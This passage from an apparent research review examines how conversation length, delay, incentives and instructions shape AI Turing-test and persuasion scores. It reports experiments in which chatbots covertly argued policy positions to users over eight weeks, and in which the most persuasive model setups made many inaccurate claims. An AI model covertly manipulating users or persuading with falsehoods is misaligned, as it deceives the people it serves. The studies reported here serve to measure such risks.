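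The Canterbury analysis also provides almost no evidence on whether duration predicts mistakes against GPT-4-Turbo, because judges made only one mistake in those 37 games. Nearly all the information comes from games in the same regression in which a man imitated a woman, where judges were wrong more than half the time.

The estimated effect was large enough to matter in practice, but the study was too small to confirm it or rule it out (p = 0.17). Each extra second raised the log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of a correct verdict by 0.001, so ten extra minutes would add 0.6 and multiply the odds by about 1.8. Because the published coefficient has only one significant digit, the multiplier could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.5, even before allowing for sampling error.

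Jones and Bergen found no link between the number of messages and accuracy in the fifteen-minute games, either overall or for any one AI witness. Judges in these games could not choose to stop early, which removes one problem, but because every game lasted the same time, the result only compares fast conversations with slow ones. Slow judges may have written longer and better questions, which could make up for asking fewer.

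### Longer conversations to read

Researchers can avoid the stopping problem by choosing how much of a conversation a transcript judge sees. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people a Reddit post followed by two comment threads of equal length, one written by Reddit users and the other by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B. The threads ranged from one to 16 comments. People picked the human thread 61% of the time overall.

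Bouleimen and colleagues predicted that longer threads would be easier to judge, but length had no significant effect (p = 0.36). When they compared each length with single comments, only threads of eight comments were significantly easier, and accuracy was close to chance again at 16 comments. Because they compared several lengths, the one significant result may well be luck. They suggest that long threads may tire readers or contain enough natural-sounding variety to hide the AI.

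If people were right 55% of the time after one comment, the accumulation model with independent cues would predict that they'd be right 69% of the time after sixteen. Repetitive cues would explain a much smaller gain, but not a drop in accuracy at the end. Judges can also skip most of a long thread, so its length may overstate how much evidence they read.

*Human or Machine?* reports a similar result for speech. People listened to recorded conversations and judged whether one of the speakers was human, and their accuracy showed no significant trend with the length of the dialogue.

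Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024) found a large apparent effect of conversation length in *X-TURING*, but most of it has a different cause. They had language models imitate a real person, using 100 turns of that person's chat history. They then asked 236 volunteers to read pairs of conversations on the same topic, one with the real person and one with the model, and identify which was which. They call the share of mistaken verdicts a pass rate, but it works like a win rate because the judges compared two conversations.

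Judges took GPT-4 for a human 51.9% of the time after 3 turns, 38.9% after 10 and 13.3% after 110. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the rate fell from 51.8% to 32.1% and then to 7.1% over the same lengths. Judges' accuracy on GPT-4 therefore rose from 61% at 10 turns to 87% at 110. The square-root model predicts 83% at 110 turns, which is close to the observed figure, so judges seem to have gathered evidence steadily as the conversation went on.

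The match is a coincidence, because the judges read only ten turns whether the conversation had 10 or 110. To avoid making people chat for hours, Wu and colleagues had the model write the first 100 turns of the longer conversations by itself, playing both sides. A person then talked to it for the last ten turns, which were the ones the judges read. The fall from 38.9% to 13.3% therefore measures how far the model's imitation had deteriorated.

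The imitations got worse partly because they became wordier. In chats with one message at a time, Claude's messages were about 2 words longer than the real person's after 3 turns and about 17 words longer after 110. Each batch of invented conversation became part of the history the model was imitating, so early departures from the person's style could grow. A real partner would have written half of those 100 turns and might have kept the model closer to the person's style. Each score also rests on only 25 pairs of conversations, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

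The change from 3 to 10 turns is closer to an ordinary change of test length, because the judges read more. GPT-4's win rate fell by 13 points and Claude's by almost 20, both from about chance. Some of this drop may have come from the imitation getting worse, since Claude's messages had grown to 12 words longer than the person's by the tenth turn. In an hour-long live test, the judge would gather evidence while the AI's imitation might be getting worse. Researchers couldn't separate these two effects from the final verdict alone, but they could by showing one group of transcript judges the first ten turns and another group the last ten.

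## How the length of a conversation changes persuasion scores

A longer conversation gives an AI more chances to change someone's mind. The AI can add facts, answer objections and learn which arguments the person takes seriously. But the person also has more time to get tired, notice a weak argument or leave, so a persuasion score could rise or fall with length.

Comparing long chats with short ones can't show whether length increases persuasion if participants choose when to stop. The same problem arises when judges end a Turing test once they feel sure. Suppose half the participants enjoy the chat, stay for nine turns and move 16 points, while the other half leave after three turns and move 2 points. The long chats would look eight times as persuasive. But if the first group moved all 16 points in the first three turns, stopping everyone at three would leave the average unchanged at 9 points.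 To measure the effect of length, researchers have to assign it at random and count the people who leave early.

### One message or a whole conversation

In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants choose when to end their conversations, which averaged seven turns and nine minutes. But the researchers randomly assigned each participant to either have a conversation or read a single 200-word message by the same model, so comparing these two groups gives the study's best evidence on length.

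| Model | Effect of a 200-word message | Effect of a conversation | Gain from conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 7.2 points | about 10.1 points | 2.9 points (41%) |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 points | 10.5 points | 3.6 points (52%) |

(The two GPT-4o effects follow from the published gain in points and in per cent.)

A message that takes about a minute to read had around two thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation. The conversation's larger effect reflects more than its length, since the AI can also respond to what the person says. The averages include people who left after two turns, so they measure the effect of offering a chat of up to ten turns, which may differ from the effect of a seven-turn chat.

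The study included three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Across models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion, so the gain of three or four points from moving from a message to a conversation was about as large as the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in persuasion. Software that picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn added 2.3 points for open models but only 0.6 for commercial ones. Giving the AI information about the participant added 0.4 points.

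The most effective of eight prompts was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction only to be persuasive. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, or 0.8 per turn, which suggests that three more turns would add 2.4 claims and about 0.7 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, so for it three more turns would add about 11 claims and 3 points.

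Those estimates assume that late claims persuade as well as early ones, and that one prompt is better than another because it produces more claims. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for the second assumption. It found that coached human experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length.

Conversations with more claims also had more false ones. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved people 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims per person, compared with about one in an average conversation. But the falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more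 persuasive.

Dropout hardly affected these scores. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after being assigned to a condition, and there were signs that the rate differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results held.

### Where in the conversation opinions move

Researchers can also ask for an opinion after every message. Each participant then gives a score at every length, so people who like long chats no longer distort the comparison. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) did this with American online workers and GPT-5 in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 after each of the AI's messages. Most conversations lasted exactly four turns, and the AI's messages were at most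 300 characters.

The most detailed results come from 84 conversations about whether social media are making people stupid. A clustering program sorted the participants into two groups by how their ratings changed. The 44 people in one group ended up about 4 points closer to the AI's position, and the 40 in the other ended up about 44 points closer. The second group's ratings moved a long way toward the AI's position early on, moved part of the way back, and then settled. For that group, a test that stopped after an early message could have given a higher score than one that ran for all four turns.

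The average shift across both groups is about 23 points, which isn't typical of either group. The program was set to find two groups and would have found two in any data, so these results don't prove that there are two kinds of people. Moore and colleagues call the behavioural findings provisional. They say the groups differ mainly in how far people moved overall, so distinguishing finer patterns over time would need larger samples.

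Some of the early movement may not have come from the arguments. Someone who put 80 when their usual answer would be 70 will tend to give a lower number the next time. Because GPT-5 always argued against the side of the scale a participant had started on, that drop counts as persuasion. The error would show up mostly at the first new rating. It can't account for shifts of 44 points, but its size is hard to estimate because the study had only nine control conversations. Moore and colleagues also warn that repeated questions can change how people behave and may encourage them to stick to an answer, which could make opinions appear to settle sooner than they would in an ordinary chat.

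In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people and language models also changed their stance less often as conversations went on, and the decline was steeper for people. From turn 21 onward, most kept the same stance.

*Ψ-Bench* (2026) suggests that stronger models' scores keep rising through six turns while weaker models' scores level off, but these scores come from an AI judge that read the conversation up to each turn. AI substitutes can be a poor guide to how people respond. Moore and colleagues had language models play the participant and compared two persuaders, GPT-5 and a program that just repeated that the claim was true or false. The simulated participants moved about 8 points further with the program than with GPT-5. In *Ψ-Bench*, smaller models sometimes repeated their arguments, and this didn't always lower their scores for effect. A simulated test might therefore reward an AI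 for going on longer even when a person would have stopped listening.

The human evidence suggests that most of the persuasion happens in the early turns, which would also explain why a single message is so persuasive in the *Levers* study. None of these studies randomly assigned people to different numbers of turns, such as two, five or ten, on the same topic. Even in a study that did, the number of turns wouldn't be enough to describe the conversations, because a turn can be two short sentences or a page of statistics.

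### The same conversation partner every week

Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, fixed the length of each conversation at ten turns and held one a week for four weeks. Each of 770 Italian adults talked about climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation, always with the same model. The model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's first message, keep later replies to about 100 words and never let the participant change the subject. The instructions did not assign it a side to argue for.

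After each session, participants rated from 1 to 100 how much the conversation had changed their opinion. This rating differs from the persuasive effect in the *Levers* study. It doesn't show which way the opinion moved, and Carrillo and colleagues describe no control group. Moore and colleagues also point out that people asked such a question may answer a different one. For example, someone might report how strongly they hold the opinion now, since that is easier to judge than how much it has changed.

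Fixing the length also doesn't stop people from leaving. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four weeks, and the final data include 770 of them. (The paper gives the number originally invited as 2,545, fewer than registered.) About 15% of the recorded conversations fell short of ten full turns, some because of lost connections. With so many people leaving, results from finishers can be far from the average for everyone who registered. If finishers moved 10 points and everyone else would have moved none, that average would be about 3 points.

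*Talk2AI* presents a dataset but doesn't report how opinions changed from the first week to the fourth, so it doesn't yet show whether the effects of repeated sessions accumulate. The data are public, and other researchers could compare the four ratings from each of the 770 people. That would at least avoid comparing people who completed the study with people who left it.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), a month-long study of false news, reports a trend in participants' behaviour during the chats. Their agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, while signs of independent thinking stayed at about 7%. They judged news better with the AI's help but didn't improve on their own. Agreement may have risen because participants were deferring to the AI more, or because they had learned it was usually right.

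### How much is left a month later

The delay before measurement can change the score more than the length of the conversation does. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained, depending on which of two sets of issues they had discussed. At that rate, an effect of 10 points would shrink to about 4. Replacing the conversation with a 200-word message, but still measuring immediately, would reduce the 10-point effect only to about 7.

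Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, followed a change in opinion for longer. In a pilot in July 2026, they assigned 4,423 people to one of two versions of a chatbot and paid them to discuss social media with it. One version argued that social media are good for mental health, and the other gave a balanced account. They first measured opinions while the chatbots still had these instructions.

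| Time since the first measurement | Difference in opinion, in standard deviations | Share of the first difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 100% |
| 3 weeks | 0.10 | 58% |
| 5 to 8 weeks | 0.06 to 0.08 | 35% to 48% |
| About 9 weeks | 0.03 | 16% |

The later values are uncertain, with standard errors of about 0.04, but the overall decline is too large to be due to chance. The share left after five to eight weeks is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found after one month, although the topics, models and countries differ.

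These figures don't show whether longer conversations have longer-lasting effects. The one-month result covers conversations, but the published comparison with a static message covers only the immediate effect. If people forget the facts from a single message sooner than an argument they took part in, the advantage of conversation would grow over time. If both effects fade at the same rate, the GPT-4o gain of 2.9 points would shrink to a little over 1 point after a month.

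### Eight weeks of passing mentions

The main experiment by Velez and colleagues tested whether an AI could persuade people in ordinary use. They invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot platform built for the study and running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people were randomly divided among three groups.

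For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued with one group about universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It argued against each person's earlier opinion. Its instructions allowed it to bring up the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. Everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

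In the final survey, one of those two comparison groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion on basic income. Everyone else chatted about autumn. Velez and colleagues could therefore compare the covert campaign with an ordinary survey chat, using people recruited in the same way.

| | Covert mentions over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
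| People assigned | 1,422 | 632 |
| Words in sentences naming basic income, per conversation (median) | 54 | 212 |
| When opinion was measured | At the end of the eight weeks | Right after the conversation |
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 (margin of error 0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Equivalent on a 0–100 scale | About 1 point | About 12 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

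The open conversation was about as persuasive as those in the *Levers* study, where people who initially disagreed with the AI moved 15.2 points on average. The covert campaign had about a tenth of that effect, and none of the seven weekly surveys during the campaign detected a change.

One reason is that the campaign reached few people. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks, two thirds of the group hadn't encountered the topic. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen, which raised the share who had seen at least one mention to 60%. Some mentions were too hedged to count as an argument for the assigned side, and 44% of the group saw at least one that did count.

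By a rough calculation from the published numbers, limited reach accounts for a factor of two in the tenfold gap. Among people who answered the final survey, being assigned to the covert group raised the chance of hearing an argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people reached, assuming the instructions had no effect on anyone else.

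Another factor of two may come from the delay. About a quarter of the respondents had given the chatbot an opening to mention basic income within 24 hours of the survey. In this group, the estimated effect on people reached was 0.14. The remaining factor of about 2.6, between 0.14 and 0.36, could come from how short the mentions were. These last two factors are less certain than the first, because the 0.14 has a margin of error from about 0.04 to 0.24, and because people who had just been asking about money or work may differ from the rest in other ways.

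### Survey chats and ordinary use

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies. These experiments measure how far a persuasive conversation moves the people who have one. The effect on a population also depends on how many people have such a conversation and how much of the change lasts. If 5% of users had a chat that moved them 10 points, and 40% of that change remained after a month, the average opinion among all users would have moved by 0.2 points.

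In practice, the share could be lower than 5%. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. An AI that brings up politics more often risks putting people off. Even the mild campaign in the experiment made users slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (differences of 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations). Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubted that people would hold long, demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey.

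Several commentators share this view with different degrees of confidence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, writes that turning persuasive ability into real-world influence may be harder. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI's advantage over professionals probably doesn't extend outside the lab. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, says that it doesn't, arguing that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had such a powerful tool, its effects should be visible by now.

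Small effects are hard to detect, so the absence of visible effects is weak evidence that there are none. In the field experiment, the covert campaign changed support for basic income by an estimated 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7. A randomised trial with 2,566 respondents could not distinguish that change from zero, so an observer watching an election could not detect it either, even though one point can decide a close race.

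Alternatively, the campaign may have been too limited to show what sustained persuasion can do. Four in ten people never encountered it, and the rest saw only a sentence or two at a time. Velez and colleagues changed the chatbot's instructions but did not train it to persuade. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material. A company willing to be less subtle could expose users to far more persuasion.

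Velez and colleagues reply that more exposure didn't produce more persuasion. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often basic income would come up. The third of people with the highest predictions went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but the persuasive effect was no larger among people with higher predictions.

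This result is limited evidence, because the experiment could easily have missed a perfectly steady increase with exposure. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, 0.034 spread over an average of 1.2 conversations would be about 0.03 standard deviations each. The top and bottom thirds, which differ by about one conversation, should then differ by about 0.03. They are roughly two standard deviations apart in predicted openings, so the expected increase is about 0.015 for each standard deviation of predicted openings. The observed value was −0.003, with a margin of error from −0.045 to 0.038, which includes 0.015.

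Other features of the design probably made persuasion easier. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm opinions, paid participants to keep using the chatbot and added features to create openings for persuasion. So the experiment is good evidence that slipping brief remarks about one policy into everyday chats does little to change the average user's views. It is much weaker evidence about people who seek out long political conversations with an AI, and it doesn't reduce the estimated effect of such conversations, since the open conversation moved people 12 points.

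Velez and colleagues had planned to survey everyone again four weeks later but cancelled because the covert effect was so small, so we don't know how much of those 12 points would have lasted. If opinions had faded as they did in the *Levers* study, the effect would have shrunk from 0.36 to about 0.14 standard deviations.

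## Pay, instructions and the choice of human competitors

The people in these studies work for a fee or for course credit, and many earn the same however well they do. Judges might therefore score poorly because they are bored rather than because the AI is convincing. Studies that compare AI with human persuaders may have the same problem, since even a weak system could seem persuasive next to people who weren't trying.

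### Paying judges to be right

*Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 88 studies of people making decisions with AI help. Researchers mentioned only a fixed payment in 41 of them and also mentioned a bonus in the other 47. To find out what a bonus does, researchers have to offer it to a randomly chosen group and not to the rest. Two experiments did this with judges of AI-made material, and the bonus didn't help in either.

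In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) showed 1,000 online workers 12 dating profiles each. People had written half of the profiles, and a version of GPT-3 trained on such profiles had written the rest. Everyone earned $1.40, and half the workers could earn another $3 by correctly identifying the source of at least nine profiles. Workers offered the bonus were right 51.6% of the time, no better than the others. With about 6,000 judgments in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a gain of three percentage points.

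Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021), in *Fooled twice*, did the same with deepfakes, which are videos altered by AI. Their 210 participants each watched 16 ten-second clips. Participants in one group could each win £3 if they had been right about a clip drawn at random at the end. That group got 9.24 clips right on average, compared with 9.11 in the group without a bonus. This study was smaller, and its results are compatible with the bonus lowering accuracy by as much as 3 percentage points or raising it by as much as 5.

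Neither bonus gave judges much reason to try harder. A worker guessing at random on the dating profiles had a 7% chance of getting at least nine out of 12 right, and someone with a true accuracy of 60% had a 23% chance. Improving from guessing to 60% accuracy would have raised a worker's average bonus by about 46 cents. In the deepfake study, each extra correct answer was worth 19 pence.

Higher pay might not have changed the results much, though. More than three quarters of the participants in the deepfake study rated their motivation at 6 or 7 out of 7, with no significant difference between the groups. In the dating profile study, judges often looked for the wrong things. Jakesch and colleagues had other workers mark profiles that seemed nonsensical or repetitive, without asking them who wrote the profiles. A simple rule based on those marks correctly identified whether a person or AI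 wrote a profile 58.8% of the time across the main experiments, compared with 51.7% for the judges. Judges tended to treat grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, although human-written profiles contained more of them, so a judge who checks grammar more carefully to earn a bonus can end up less accurate. In the chat studies described earlier, judges often made the opposite mistake and took typos as proof of a human.

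Two comparisons without random assignment suggest that bonuses have small effects at most. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) repeated a fact-checking experiment with an added bonus for accuracy. Accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *ChatBench* (2025) ran one pilot without a bonus and another with one, in which people answered questions alone or with a chatbot's help. Average accuracy on the mathematics questions was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons, and conversations were slightly longer. The researchers worried that a bonus would tempt people to look up the answers elsewhere.

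*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), a classroom study, appears to show that rewarding students for their scores helps them improve. Students read a passage one sentence at a time and tried to spot where a language model had taken over from the human author. One group received two points of extra credit for 30 minutes of play, whatever their score. The other group's credit depended on their score, and only that group improved with practice (a correlation of 0.42 between rounds played and score, against −0.06 in the first group).

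However, the second group had also received a detailed guide to recognising machine text, and in an exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a high score. The credit rule also rewarded playing more. A student needed 500 points for full credit, which would take about 240 rounds at the average of 2.08 points per round. Better instruction and far more practice could explain the improvement without any extra effort per round. Some students found that always choosing the last sentence earned points with no work, and Dugan and colleagues removed their answers.

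On this evidence, a bonus for accuracy is unlikely to account for much of the 25-point rise in Rahimov and colleagues' double chat, though it can't be ruled out. The judges in the two randomised experiments could only look at what they were given. In a live test, a judge who tries harder can also ask better questions, and neither experiment measured how much that helps.

### What judges are told about the odds

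Instructions can change a pass rate even if judges get no better at the task. Suppose judges know that a share p of the witnesses are AIs and want to be right as often as possible. In the bell-curve model used earlier, with impressions measured from the midpoint between the two curves, they should answer "human" only when their impression exceeds

ln(p/(1 − p))/d′.

If half the witnesses are AIs, the cut-off is zero. When d′ is small, any other share moves the cut-off far from zero, because the judge's impression is weak evidence compared with the stated odds. The table shows the result for d′ = 0.5.

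| Share of AIs the judge is told | AIs called human | Humans called human | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 97% | 99% | 75% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 1% | 3% | 75% |

The same AI facing equally perceptive judges could have a pass rate of 97% or 1%. A three-party test avoids this problem.

Real people adjust much less than this. Köbis and colleagues told participants that each video had a 50% chance of being fake and checked that they had understood. Participants still answered "authentic" 67.4% of the time, and 14 of them gave that answer for every video. Neither the bonus nor a text about the dangers of deepfakes changed this tendency. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people may have carried over the odds from everyday life, where nearly all videos are real.

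Language models respond differently, which matters when they replace human judges. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were by humans or AIs. Adding a sentence about the share of AI texts changed c, the measure of response bias, by 0.42 on average, and d′, the measure of how well the models told the texts apart, by 0.13. With a d′ of 0.5, a change of 0.42 in c would move a 40% pass rate to 25% or 57%, depending on the direction of the change. In five of six model families, training a text predictor to be an assistant changed it from underweighting the stated share to overweighting it.

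Judges also may not know there is anything to detect. In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), people who weren't told to look for deepfakes identified them with 51% accuracy, compared with 66% for people in earlier work who knew what they were looking for. The two figures come from separate studies, so the instruction may explain only part of the gap. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* concluded that a warning label doesn't help people look closer and find the flaws for themselves.

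### Practice, feedback and switching roles

Telling judges whether they were right doesn't reliably improve their accuracy. Milička and colleagues' Czech participants scored about ten points higher on average with feedback than without it. Jakesch and colleagues had another 1,000 workers judge professional profiles and gave half of them feedback, but found no difference (51.2% correct with feedback). Dugan and colleagues showed students the true author after every round, and those without the guide still didn't improve.

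One possible reason is that the Czech readers always compared a human passage with an AI passage, so they could more easily see which clue had misled them. Someone who learns that a single dating profile came from an AI can't tell which of its features were signs of AI writing. The AI in the profile study had also been trained on real profiles, so there may have been less to learn.

Training people to spot fake photographs of faces has also had mixed results. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) lists earlier experiments. In one, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 59.0%. In another, it rose from 59.7% to 64.3%, which wasn't statistically significant. In a third, accuracy on fake images rose from 51.9% to 65.2%, but this could just be because participants became more suspicious. The review found little evidence on how long any gain lasts.

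In many live tests, people take turns as judge and witness, which gives them practice. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the online workers became more accurate over the session even though nobody learned the results until the end. They may have improved by questioning witnesses, or by answering questions themselves and noticing how a real person responds under suspicion. To separate these explanations, researchers could have some people only judge.

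Playing the judge could also make someone a more convincing human witness. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) provides indirect evidence from written texts. Some writers saw a warning about AI detection before submitting, and others didn't. Judges then compared 1,999 pairs of texts, one from each group, and picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54.1% of the time. An AI that tied with the unwarned writers would win about 46% of comparisons with the warned ones. The change is small, but it came from a single warning to the humans, without any change to the AI or the judges.

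### Arguing with something that won't change its mind

In persuasion studies, what people believe about their partner may affect how much they resist. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of taste, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Tomaino and his co-author Jung told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view.

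People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many said it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to change a chatbot's mind, so they resist its arguments less.

ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports no such effect. Nearly 1,000 people talked to a language model, and it reduced their confidence in inaccurate beliefs whether they thought it was a human or an AI. The topics may explain the difference. Someone defending a taste for morning runs has to come up with their own counterarguments, so a lack of enthusiasm for arguing could matter a lot. Belief in a conspiracy theory depends more on facts, which the model supplies in either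 case. Nobody seems to have tested both kinds of topic in the same experiment.

Tomaino's result complicates comparisons between AI and human persuaders, because participants often guess which one they are talking to. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a study in which almost all participants worked out that they were talking to GPT-4. If people argue less with a partner they think is an AI, some of AI's lead over human persuaders could come from participants' beliefs about AI rather than from its arguments.

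### Human persuaders with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) wanted to give AI more motivated human competitors. In their study, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions. Most of the quiz takers chatted during the quiz with a persuader who argued for a right or a wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, or one of 354 people recruited online. Quiz takers earned more for right answers, and human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

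| Persuader's aim | Chose Claude's answer | Chose the human's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Because persuaders argued for the right answer about half the time, a quiz taker who ignored them completely would agree with them on about 50% of questions. Claude therefore moved agreement 17.5 points above that baseline and the humans moved it 9.9 points, which makes Claude's influence nearly twice as large. (With two options, following a truthful persuader is the same as answering correctly, yet the paper puts accuracy with a truthful Claude at 82.4%. The comparison between persuaders is probably safer than the exact levels.)

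The length of the quiz also affected the result. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about 1 point with each further question, so it would be about 4 points by the tenth. People learned to discount what Claude said. They agreed with it 60.5% of the time after a question on which it had argued for the wrong answer and they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right one, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Agreement with human persuaders barely fell in the same situation.

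A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not clearly beat the same humans overall (62.6% against 59.3%), but it was better at promoting wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because Liu, Salvi and colleagues tested DeepSeek later, with different quiz takers.

These human persuaders had a reason to try but no special skill. They also wrote an average of only 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. UBC Science similarly reports that GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader.

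### Lay people, debaters and canvassers

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* is the most thorough attempt to find humans who could out-persuade AI. Hackenburg and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. These included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. In the first three experiments, an AI or a human argued for one of ten British policy positions, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

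Hackenburg and colleagues used several leading models and told them to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier *Levers* study. They found their strongest lay persuaders through a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants, and invited roughly the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

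| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random lay people | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
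| 43 of those debaters after coaching | £30 | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All groups except the random lay people competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, averaging between £8 and £10, based on how they did relative to the AI. The debaters chose the ten policy positions themselves, picking those they expected to argue best.

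Selection, pay and preparation all differed between rows, so the table can't show which of them made people more persuasive. Pay alone doesn't explain the ranking, because the canvassers earned several times as much per hour as the tournament winners and did about equally well.

The coaching is a cleaner test because the same debaters competed before and after it. Over two four-hour sessions, they could talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their past conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1 point, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues analyzed both rounds together, the AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before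 coaching and 4.1 after. The published leads of 4.6 and 4.1 points suggest a smaller change, but they come from different analyses.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human's effect separately, because an average can hide a few exceptional individuals. Their method pulled each estimate towards the group's average to allow for luck. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's, and the highest, from a coached debater, was 4 points lower. Without the adjustment, three estimates exceeded the AI's by a margin usually considered significant, fewer than the roughly 16 that chance alone would have produced.

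The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew relatively more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. Because these figures compare the AI with humans, they don't show how well knowledge protects people from persuasion in general. The lead was also smaller among people who already leaned towards the position (3.7 points) than among those who leaned against it (8.7 points).

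In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £820,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 12 pence, so "three times as effective" is only a rough estimate, but the difference of about 15 pence is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of that difference came from larger donations, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

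In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed the persuadees. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still detectable. When people from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

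### Making the AI write as slowly as a person

The debaters wrote 54-word replies and took about 95 seconds over each. The AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, so over seven replies it could send about 2,000 words to a debater's fewer than 400. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also tested an AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error from −1.7 to 1.6).

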